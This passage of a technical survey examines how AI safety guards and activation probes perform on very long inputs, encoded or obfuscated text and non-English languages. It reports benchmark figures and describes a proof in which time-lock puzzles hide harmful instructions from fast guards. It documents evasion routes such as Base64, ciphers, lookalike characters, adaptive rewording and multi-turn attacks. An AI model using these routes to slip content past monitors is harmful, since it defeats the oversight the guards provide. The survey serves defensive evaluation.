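At 32,768 words, the best single sharpening setting raised F1 from 40.21 to 56.22. That recovers about 38% of the F1 lost between 256 and 32,768 words, compared with about 89% for chunking. Sharpening also requires access to the guard's internals, so an operator can't use it on a guard that a vendor offers only as a remote service.

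### Routing by length

The best setting depends on input length and on whether the guard is checking a prompt or a reply. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table for each guard, with one entry for each combination of eight lengths and two types of text. Each entry holds the setting that gave the highest F1 on the development part of the benchmark, which can be "do nothing".

In use, the guard first reads the whole input. If its verdict is "unsafe", the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting chosen for that length and type of text and runs a second pass with it.

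A single well-chosen chunk size provides most of the gain without this routing. It raised the six guards' average score over five test sets from 61.77 to 82.16, compared with 83.56 for full routing. An operator who lacks labelled data for every length can therefore use one chunk size throughout.

With routing, chunking processed 1.44 times as many tokens as one ordinary pass on 256-word inputs and 2.94 times as many on 32,768-word inputs. For sharpening, the figures were 1.48 and 1.76. Both methods use more tokens than a single pass because the guard reads the whole input before any second pass. Chunking probably uses the most because a generative guard needs its instructions again with every chunk. Splitting a 32,768-word input into 256-word chunks also requires 128 separate calls, although an operator can run them in parallel.

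### The size of the gains

With routing, chunking raises scores by 21.79 points on average and sharpening by 12.56. These averages mix F1 with recall, because two of the five test sets contain only attacks. The last column of the table gives the score of a guard that flags everything, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe items in each set.

| Test set | Measure | Guards alone | Chunking | Sharpening | Flag everything |
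|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard benchmark | F1 | 64.86 | 82.03 | 76.41 | 73.3 |
| Long jailbreak prompts | Recall | 73.59 | 100.00 | 79.84 | 100.0 |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | Recall | 65.00 | 81.25 | 75.17 | 100.0 |
| Long replies, Qwen3Guard test | F1 | 51.82 | 78.47 | 71.41 | 69.9 |
| Long replies, ReasoningShield test | F1 | 53.58 | 76.03 | 68.81 | 50.4 |
| Mean | | 61.77 | 83.56 | 74.33 | 78.7 |

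Recall on an attack-only set doesn't measure false alarms, so chunking's perfect score on the jailbreak prompts doesn't show that the guards could distinguish attacks from harmless text. F1 penalises false alarms, but only lightly when more than half of the items are unsafe, as in the LongGuard benchmark. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 close to zero.

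False-positive rates are more informative. On the LongGuard benchmark, the guards wrongly flagged 16.92% of safe inputs on their own, 29.40% with chunking and 21.94% with sharpening. On the Qwen3Guard replies, chunking raised the rate from 26.33% to 31.53%, while sharpening lowered it to 20.44%. Both methods lowered the rate on the ReasoningShield replies.

These reductions probably come from unreadable outputs, which count as errors until a second pass replaces them with a readable verdict. Routing can't remove a genuine false alarm, because it never reverses an "unsafe" verdict.

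The gains from chunking also varied widely between guards. The two Nemotron guards each gained about 40 points, and LlamaGuard3 gained 26.36. YuFeng-XGuard gained 22.68, but mostly on the jailbreak prompts, where it had returned unreadable output most of the time. Its average gain on the other four test sets was 6 points.

Chunking and sharpening hardly changed the scores of guards that already did well. Chunking lowered PolyGuard's score by 0.08 points and raised Qwen3Guard's by 1.75, while sharpening raised them by 1.29 and 1.56 respectively. Qwen3Guard still has a serious weakness at 32,768 words, so its small average gain shouldn't reassure anyone screening very long files. Operators should test chunking on their own guard and input lengths before paying for the extra tokens.

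Chunking also improved detection in other kinds of filler, raising mean F1 from 47.0 to 71.0 in chatbot conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 in source code, and from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text.

### False alarms over many chunks

A document of 32,000 words makes 125 chunks of 256 words. If the guard wrongly flags each chunk with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of flagging the document is

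1 − (1 − p)^125.

A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per chunk would flag about 47% of harmless documents, and one with a rate of 0.1% would flag about 12%. To flag only 1% of harmless documents, the guard could wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,400 harmless chunks. A developer would need a very large set of harmless text to confirm such a low rate.

In practice, errors are correlated because chunks from the same document share a subject, vocabulary and author. A guard that wrongly flags one page of a security manual as an attack will probably flag other pages too. At the extreme, if the guard flags either every chunk of a document or none, a 0.5% false-positive rate per chunk is also a 0.5% rate per document. The true rate for most collections of documents will fall between 0.5% and 47%.

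Correlation lowers the total false-alarm rate but concentrates the false alarms among some customers. The guard could block most of a hospital's or a security team's files even though the average over all customers looks acceptable.

Chen and colleagues measured false alarms directly. The table gives their results for 32,768-word inputs, averaged over the six guards. The false-alarm figure for whole inputs averages the guards' separate results.

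| Chunk size | Chunks | Safe inputs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 15.8% | 40.21 |
| 512 words | 64 | 34.93% | 77.54 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.40% | 78.10 |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.72% | 77.36 |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.45% | 76.06 |

F1 hardly changes between chunk sizes, but the false-alarm rate more than doubles. Choosing by F1 alone would favor 256-word chunks over 512-word chunks for a gain of about half a point, while wrongly flagging another tenth of all harmless documents.

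The false-positive rates also rise more slowly than they would if errors were independent. With 256-word chunks, the guards flagged 14.22% of safe inputs that fit in one chunk and 20.76% of those that needed four. That increase corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 2.6% for each added chunk. If that rate were constant and the errors independent, the guards would flag about 97% of safe inputs with 128 chunks, but they flagged 45.40%. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, but so would averaging over guards with very different false-positive rates, so the comparison can't measure the correlation.

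These rates don't predict how often the system will flag ordinary files. Many of the safe samples came from tests designed to provoke false alarms, which raises the rates, while the use of screened filler lowers them. The reliable way to set the threshold is to run the complete chunked system on whole harmless documents of the kind it will receive and base the threshold on how many it flags.

### Combining evidence from several chunks

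A guard that scores chunks separately can miss meaning that is spread across them. The defense is to combine evidence before reaching a verdict. Routing does this in a limited way by keeping an "unsafe" verdict on the whole input even if the guard judges every chunk safe. This rule added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to the average score, but most of the test sets contain a single unsafe passage in harmless text, which the guard can catch by scoring chunks separately.

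A system can also keep each chunk's score instead of reducing it to a yes or no. Suppose three chunks of a document each score 40% and the threshold is 50%. A system that flags a document only when a chunk exceeds the threshold would allow this one. A system that averages the three highest scores and flags anything above 35% would catch it. It would also allow a harmless document with one chunk at 60% and the rest at 5%, which the first system would flag, because the average is only 23%.

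The same arithmetic would hide one planted sentence on an otherwise harmless page. An operator worried about both planted sentences and scattered evidence needs to apply both rules, each with its own threshold for whole documents, and count their combined false alarms.

Activation probes start with an advantage over guards that receive isolated chunks, because each token's activations reflect the text before it.

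### Gemini's probes on very long prompts

In the most detailed test of probes on long inputs, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for a guard to detect because they can closely resemble requests from defenders or ordinary programmers. The probes were trained on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, using activations from one layer halfway through the model.

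The researchers then tested the probes on prompts filled with public source code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the attack prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last body of code.

A plain average fails at this length. In the earlier example, where a 50-token request scored 4 per token and harmless tokens scored −1, a 900,000-token prompt would average −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for entirely harmless text. An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but each harmless token still gets a little weight, which adds up over about 900,000 tokens and pulls the average down.

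MultiMax replaces the average with a maximum, which harmless text elsewhere can't lower. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a vector y_j. Each of the probe's heads, which here are simply learned scoring vectors v_h, finds its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds the results:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Each head can pick a different token, so evidence from separate places adds up. This method shares chunking's weakness, because a longer text contains more tokens that could score high by accident.

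A rolling-window probe requires several neighbouring tokens to look suspicious together. For each head, it computes an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 tokens,

v̄_t = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, with j running from t − 9 to t,

and takes the highest of these averages. Here v_j is the head's score for token j and a_j is its attention weight. With equal weights, a lone harmless token that scores 4 among neighbours at −1 gives a window average of −0.5, whereas MultiMax would use the full 4. A 50-token request that scores 4 throughout gives 4 under either method.

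The results follow this reasoning closely. The last three rows are Gemini models that judged the prompts directly.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |
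| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |
| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed most attacks, although they write that these probes flag too much. MultiMax did flag too much. The researchers set every probe's threshold on short prompts, and the false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe rose from 1.12% on short harmless prompts to 82.14% on long ones. It also caught every long attack, which is another example of why recall means little by itself.

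The paper's further experiments used the rolling-window probe. A variant trained the same way, but using the maximum single-token score at inference, had a slightly lower overall error, though its results varied much more between training runs. The differences among the best methods are small in absolute terms. The reported miss rates match whole numbers out of 231 attacks, so 3.03% would be seven missed attacks and Flash's 6.06% would be 14.

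Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked as well as the new designs, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The main advantage of rolling windows is therefore their lower training cost. On 12 public classification tasks where input length didn't change between training and use, attention probes did as well as any other design.

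The threshold matters as much as the design. When the researchers chose a threshold by giving missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the rolling-window probe's false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts fell from 1.23% to 0.37%, but its miss rate on long attacks rose from 3.03% to 9.96%.

Attacks whose purpose became clear only over several turns remained hard to detect. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of them, while Flash missed 13.51%. An older probe that tracks a moving average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless security conversations. The training data had just 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

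Another way to improve a probe with little extra compute is to change what the main model computes before the probe reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message. On three open-weight models, they tested probes against kinds of attack missing from the training data. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 4 points for a probe that reads a single position, and it usually helped MultiMax and attention probes too. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well overall as asking for "malicious" or "benign". These gains may not carry over to very long prompts, because unfamiliar lengths are a different problem from unfamiliar attacks.

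### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues chose the two thresholds of their cascade by starting with a system that sends every input to the larger model. They then used the probe alone for more and more inputs, working inward from its lowest and highest scores and starting with the inputs that added the least error for each call to the larger model saved.

Some of these transfers reduced the error, because the probe was right about some inputs that the larger model got wrong. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to the larger model therefore increased both the error and the cost. One cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every budget. The confidence intervals overlap at most settings, so the savings are better established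 than the gain in accuracy.

The paper gives two figures for the share of inputs that the lowest-error cascade passes to its second stage, 8% in the main results and about 3% in an appendix. Either share would be cheap to process if long and short inputs were equally likely to reach that stage. But a 900,000-token prompt costs as much to read as 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so an operator with many long inputs should budget by tokens.

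A cascade could also make chunking more practical. The system could send documents with a suspicious chunk to a larger model rather than block them, so a false alarm would use extra computing time but not block a user's work. At the false-alarm rates measured for 32,768-word inputs, though, the larger model would have to read a third or more of all harmless documents.

None of this solves the problem of an attacker who adapts to the guard. When another Gemini model reworded attacks to disguise their purpose, the rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%, even though the prompts were short. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite other researchers who argue that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

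## Why do filters miss encoded text, and does decoding it first help?

A rule that blocks the word "hello" doesn't match `aGVsbG8=`, the same word in Base64, a standard way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Classifier guards have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes it as a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read.

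Decoding the text first solves this problem if a program can recover the plain text, as it can for many encodings. The extra step also has drawbacks, mostly for harmless text.

### What a guard has to do to read each encoding

| Task | Harmless example | Can a fixed program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a standard encoding | "hello" as `aGVsbG8=` | Yes, exactly |
| Normalise characters | "hello" in full-width letters, ｈｅｌｌｏ | Yes, but letters from other alphabets need a separate table |
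| Remove invisible characters | "hello" with zero-width spaces between the letters | Yes, but some scripts need some of these characters |
| Reason through a cipher | "hello" as "ifmmp", each letter moved one place along the alphabet | Only if it tries the right cipher |

Ciphers are the hardest to decode because you can't tell from the text which rule produced it. A program can quickly try all 25 shifts of the alphabet. But there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange 26 letters, so breaking a general substitution takes some knowledge of how language works. SoK also describes instructions split into fragments that look harmless until the model joins them. Decoding doesn't help against these because every fragment may already be plain text.

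An encoded instruction is only dangerous if the main model can read it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of encoded harmful requests on five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Base64 requests succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, and requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, never did. Requests with the vowels removed, which are much closer to English, succeeded up to 9% of the time. These rates don't show whether the models failed to decode the requests or decoded and refused them. Larger and newer models may read far more encodings than these.

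### Which encodings guards miss

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher. Both blocked most of the harmful prompts containing invisible characters or lookalike letters. When the harmful prompts were in full-width letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none, although a single normalisation step would have turned those prompts back into ordinary text.

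WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts written with combining marks, which are accents added to letters. But it also flagged 45 of the 100 harmless prompts in plain text, so the 25 blocks are no evidence that it recognised anything harmful.

The study mainly aimed to find out why guards miss encoded prompts. A guard may fail to read the text, or it may detect the harmful content internally and still output "safe". Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on each guard's activations for plain prompts, then applied it to the encoded ones. With invisible characters, prompts that the guard allowed but the probe flagged as harmful made up about 8% of all harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7% for WildGuard. More safety training could plausibly fix those misses, because the guard's activations already contain the information.

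These estimates are fragile. They were 17 and 23 until the researchers stopped testing the probe on encoded versions of its training prompts. For ciphers, they could not get a reliable estimate.

Another reason to suspect that the guards can't read most ciphers is that the general model behind Llama Guard 3 could decode only 7 of the 19 encodings to any extent, and the one behind WildGuard only 5. If the guards inherited that limit, training them to judge text better won't help with the other encodings, which something else would have to decode first.

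### Preparing text for the guard

A preprocessor can decode the text before the guard scores it. The order of its steps matters, and it should work on a copy so that the original is preserved.

The first step is to put the text into a canonical Unicode form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. NFKC normalisation merges such variants and converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. It does not convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because they are different letters that look alike. NFKC can also change meaning, for instance by turning 5² into 52.

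The next step deals with invisible and lookalike characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect both. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because Persian uses one to stop neighbouring letters from joining, several Indian scripts use them to control letter shapes, and many emoji need them to hold their parts together. A 2023 draft of the standard has a section on the limited contexts in which identifiers, such as usernames, may contain joining characters. A guard's preprocessor could follow the same principle, keeping joining characters where the script needs them and removing them between Latin letters.

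For lookalikes, the standard comes with a table that maps about 6,565 characters to others they resemble. The blogger paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that this table is for detection, not normalisation. Software uses it to reduce two strings to "skeletons" and check whether they match. The skeleton of "modem" is "rnodern", because "m" looks like "rn", and "modern" has the same skeleton. A skeleton would make poor input for a guard, and documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, warns that it is not for display, storage or transmission either.

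A filter can instead replace lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. This leaves ordinary Russian or Greek text intact, but it misses words written entirely in lookalikes. NFKC should be applied before lookalike replacement because the two give different results for 31 characters. For example, the long s, "ſ", becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the lookalike table.

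The preprocessor then looks for stretches of text that fit a standard encoding, decodes them, and keeps the readable results. The readability check is necessary because ordinary words can also be valid encoded data. For example, "data" is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. Any conversion to lower case must come after decoding, because Base64 treats "A" and "a" as different symbols.

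Decoded text may contain another encoding, so the preprocessor has to repeat its steps. With four possible decoders at each layer, one string could have 4 candidate readings after one layer, 16 after two and 64 after three. The operator therefore needs to limit the number of layers, candidates and bytes of output. If the preprocessor reaches a limit, the system should treat the remaining text as unread rather than safe, for example by sending it to a larger model.

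Finally, the guard scores both the original and the decoded text. A wrong decoding may destroy evidence in the original, and the words around an encoded passage often show what the sender wants done with it. As with chunking, each extra version adds a chance of a false alarm, so the operator should set the threshold using the complete pipeline.

Legitimate encoded data is common. Emails carry attachments in Base64, web pages embed images the same way, and web addresses replace spaces and symbols with codes. Blocking everything encoded would block them too. Decoding lets the guard check the content, but it uses computing time on files that contain no text.

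The operator must also choose whether to send the main model the original text or the cleaned copy. With the original, the model may still interpret something the preprocessor failed to decode. Sending the cleaned copy means the guard and the model receive the same text, but the cleaning may damage a formula or a Persian name.

### How much preprocessing helps

*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a preprocessor that replaces lookalike characters with standard letters, removes spaces inserted between letters, collapses repeated characters and changes leetspeak digits back to letters. The preprocessor leaves web addresses, emails and numbers unchanged.

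The classifier's F1 score, averaged over its labels, was 0.496 on clean text. Six kinds of obfuscation lowered it to 0.405 on average, and preprocessing recovered 6.9 of the 9 points lost. Preprocessing also reduced the share of predictions that obfuscation changed from 8.7% to 3.0%. Lookalike characters then had no effect, but leetspeak still changed 2.4% of predictions.

The preprocessor doesn't restore missing Polish accents, because removing them loses information and the classifier already worked well enough without them. The developers acknowledge that the test favours the method, because the preprocessor reverses changes they made themselves.

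Normalisation alone doesn't cover standard encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tests an input scanner for payments by AI agents. The scanner caught instructions that used lookalike characters, zero-width characters or full-width letters, but missed those in Base64 or URL encoding. The paper recommends adding a decoding step for these two encodings, but didn't test nested encodings. The scanner's false alarms on 50 harmless texts came mostly from Hebrew policy text, code blocks with payment terms, and numbered tutorials.

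*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding layer in front of LlamaGuard. The layer first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, it translates the text into English if it is in Zulu, and otherwise tries different alphabet shifts until a language detector recognises English. The researchers also fine-tuned LlamaGuard by training a small set of added parameters. They then tested each part on 1,879 harmful prompts in ten disguises, three of which the decoding layer can reverse.

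| System | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.67% |
| With both | 92.09% |

Without fine-tuning, decoding raised detection by 18.58 points. If all of that gain came from the three disguises that decoding can reverse, detection on those rose by about 62 points. But once the guard had been fine-tuned, decoding added only 0.42 points. Even if all of the fine-tuned guard's remaining misses were in those three disguises, it must have caught at least 72% of the prompts that used them without decoding.

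The fine-tuned filter may have learned to read encoded text, or only to treat it as suspicious. The false-alarm test can't settle this, because its 2,000 safe prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless encoded text. An operator whose users send encoded data would need to test the filter on harmless encoded text before relying on fine-tuning alone.

The same gap limits what we know about whether decoding causes more false alarms. Yang and colleagues combine detection and false alarms into one score, a geometric mean. Their published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for LlamaGuard, with or without decoding. That is reassuring for everyday English requests, but it is weak evidence about email attachments or program files. The full system's false-alarm rate is unclear because its score, 96.44, is higher than a geometric mean could be at 92.09% detection, even with no false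 alarms.

A system can also detect encoded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the number of characters per token. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give common letter sequences their own tokens, so ordinary English has more characters per token than encoded text. The paper compared original prompts with reversed, Base64, shifted-alphabet, leetspeak and binary versions, using the Qwen-3 and GPT-4o tokenizers. Every comparison had a t-statistic above 400, and about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance.

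A t-statistic grows with the number of samples, though, so an operator can't use it to work out how many prompts a threshold would misclassify. They also can't use the count to tell a hidden instruction from a harmless attachment, so the count is more useful for deciding what to decode than what to block.

### Training a guard on obfuscated text

Instead of preprocessing the input, developers can train the guard on disguised text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the small Russian and English guard, is trained this way and has no input normaliser. About 10% of its training examples are mechanically obfuscated copies of other examples. The copies include both safe and unsafe text so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every odd-looking message as an attack.

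Oblakov and colleagues published their own evaluation in September 2026, with results for eight changes to Russian requests. Each row of the table is based on about 345 harmful and 450 safe requests, and the unchanged row uses the same requests before they were changed.

| Change to the text | Harmful requests missed | Safe requests flagged | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% | – |
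| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% | No |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% | No |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% | Yes |
| Symbols inserted | 9.9% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Symbols replacing letters | 12.2% | 12.7% | Yes |
| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% | Yes |
| Informal rewriting | 30.7% | 10.7% | No |

Converting text to lower case before it reaches the guard would probably avoid some of these errors. A request with random capitals then becomes identical to the original in lower case, which the guard handles about as well as unchanged text. Misses on these requests should therefore fall from 13.6% to about 4.6%, and false alarms from 19.3% to about 3.3%. This would help more than training on thousands of examples with random capitals did.

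Informal rewriting changes the words themselves, so there is no encoding to reverse. The guard missed nearly a third of the harmful requests rewritten this way, and only a better understanding of the language would help it catch more.

A guard can also become too dependent on the exact encoding it saw in training. An earlier version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, because the training data converted a few letters differently from the test. After the developers made the conversions match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The mismatch seems to have had a large effect, though other changes between the versions may have contributed to the improvement.

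More data did not solve the problem either. Over six rounds of added examples and one change of training objective, the model repeatedly either caught more obfuscated attacks but flagged more obfuscated harmless text, or flagged less harmless text but missed more attacks. All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the data or the model's size was the limit.

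Results from a larger guard suggest size may help. Across all the altered requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 15% of attacks and flagged 5% of safe requests, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 13% of attacks and flagged 13% of safe requests. Qwen3Guard also took about ten times as long per request. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data included zero-width characters, leetspeak and phonetic spelling, but this test did not, so its performance on them is unknown.

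### A proof that some models can't be filtered

Better decoders and more training can keep reducing these losses. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, a guard much faster than the model can't catch everything.

The theorem on input filters makes several assumptions. The guard can send test prompts to the model during training, but it can't access the model's internals once in use. It must let harmless prompts through, and these must be numerous and varied. The proof also needs a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

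Informally, the theorem is that for any such source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no guard much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and they take about as little work to produce as the harmless ones.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The version in the proof, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, asks for

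r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, one step after another. The creator of the puzzle knows them and can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is far smaller.

In a toy example with p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, finding the answer without the primes takes a million squarings. With the primes, the exponent shrinks to 16, and the answer is the remainder when 2¹⁶ is divided by 33, which is 31. Anyone can factor 33, so a real puzzle uses primes hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades.

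In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The guard doesn't, and without the solution it can't practically distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The attack depends entirely on this difference in computing time, so the proof is a mathematical version of Red Hat's argument that a guard using less compute than the model leaves a permanent vulnerability.

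In the formal theorem, a guard is "much faster" than its model if its running time grows more slowly than t^ε for some ε between 0 and 1, where t is the number of steps the model can run. If ε were one half and the model could run a trillion steps, the proof would cover guards limited to well under a million. It doesn't rule out a guard that is only slightly faster than its model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover much more powerful guards, but those assume the model cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret key or a public key of its own.

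Their theorem on output filters covers guards that may run for longer than the model. For any model with sufficiently varied outputs, it constructs another model whose harmful outputs no efficient guard can distinguish from the first model's. It also constructs the definition of harm, under which an output is harmful because of a message locked inside it that the guard has no time to extract. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to outputs such as a complicated plan whose consequences are hard to foresee than to a reply that openly explains how to commit a crime.

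These existence results show that no method of building fast external guards can work for every possible model. They don't show that any particular guard fails on ordinary traffic, or how often. The model in the input theorem is specially built to search its prompts for puzzles, and building it requires knowing both the source of harmless prompts and the list of harmful ones in advance. The theorem also doesn't explain why guards miss Base64, which any computer can decode in a fraction of a second.

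Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked artificial until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. One example can't show how likely the same is for language models, but Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which prompts based on a similar gap in computing power got past deployed guards.

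The proof applies to guards outside the model. An activation probe reads the results of the model's own computation, so it may have access to a decoded instruction without decoding it itself. The proof doesn't rule out that approach, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognise the instruction.

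## How well do guards work in languages other than English?

A guard can miss a plain-text request in Amharic if its rules or training examples are mostly in English. On some tests, the best recent models perform almost as well in other languages as in English, but one guard's F1 score fell by 43 points on text translated into African languages. Some guards also flag more harmless text in unfamiliar languages.

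### Why performance depends on language

A rule-based guard that matches "password" misses the Turkish "şifre". Adding "şifre" isn't enough if the rule looks for whole words between spaces, because Turkish attaches endings to the word, as in "şifrem" ("my password") and "şifrenizi" ("your password" as the object of a verb). Such a rule also fails in Thai and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

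Classifier guards depend on their training examples, most of which are in English. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) notes that Llama Guard's developers trained it mainly on English and warned that it might be unreliable in other languages. A guard may be built on a general model that handles a language well, but it must also learn which requests in that language are dangerous.

Tokenisers add a less visible problem by splitting text in some languages into more tokens than in others. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language rare in the tokeniser's training text breaks into several. In the worst case, a tokeniser that works from raw bytes uses one token per byte. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Thai, Hindi or Amharic character three. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three characters and nine bytes,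 so it can take up to nine tokens, where "hello" normally takes one. The ratio over a whole text is usually much lower. An operator can measure it by running the guard's own tokeniser on the same document in each language.

An inspection window holds a fixed number of tokens, so if a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a guard that truncates at 512 tokens reads a third as much of the document. A guard that splits the text needs 18 windows for a document that takes six in English, which gives it three times as many chances to raise a false alarm. An instruction that takes 200 tokens in English grows to 600, so no single 512-token window can hold it.

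Fragmentation may also make the text harder to understand. In *CREST*, a study of a small guard for 100 languages, Bansal and Mishra (2025) blame fragmentation for their guard's unreliable results in Icelandic, which has complex word endings. They give no token counts, so this explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

Part of the measured difference comes from the benchmarks, most of which are machine translations of English prompts. A bad translation can lose the harmful meaning while the prompt keeps its "unsafe" label, which makes a guard look worse than it is. Guards can also look better than they are, because even good translations keep English subjects and phrasing. Bansal and Mishra's larger model averaged F1 scores between 83 and 86 on translated benchmarks in 11 languages, but only 56.79 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring text about cultural harms.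 That collection also tests a different idea of harm, so translation can't account for the whole gap.

### Both error rates on multilingual benchmarks

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tested their own guard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, alongside other guards on two multilingual collections. PolyGuardPrompts contains about 29,000 prompts with replies, from a project covering 17 languages. RTP-LX contains toxic prompts in many languages. The results pool all languages and give accuracy A, precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R, but no false-positive rate. The three figures are enough to calculate it. The unsafe share of the test set is

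π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P],

and the false-positive rate is

πR(1 − P) / [P(1 − π)].

On PolyGuardPrompts, Qwen3Guard in strict mode has an accuracy of 0.8959, a precision of 0.8858 and a recall of 0.8710. These figures imply that 43% of the prompts are unsafe and that the guard's false-positive rate is 8.5%. The table shows the results for user prompts, with false-positive rates calculated the same way.

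| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: harmful missed | Safe flagged | RTP-LX: harmful missed | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42% | 2% | 71% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 36% | 2% | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (loose) | 25% | 3% | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 13% | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13% | 8% | 23% | 13% |
| GraniteGuardian | 21% | 15% | 7% | 61% |
| SingGuard-8B | 11% | 10% | 14% | 19% |

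Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024, miss a lot of harmful text but rarely flag harmless text. The newer guards catch more but also flag more harmless text. On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard's misses fall from 65% to 17% when its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe. Both rows use the same model and languages, so a large part of the difference between guards on RTP-LX comes from how rude or offensive text must be before each guard counts it as unsafe.

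F1 scores on RTP-LX barely reflect this, so they are a poor basis for choosing a guard. About 75% of the prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.860. GraniteGuardian scored 0.875 while wrongly flagging three-fifths of the safe prompts. About 95% of the replies are unsafe, so flagging all of them would score 0.973. GraniteGuardian had the best score on the replies, 0.9734, but its figures imply that it flagged nearly every safe one. SingGuard-8B scored 0.966 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the safe replies.

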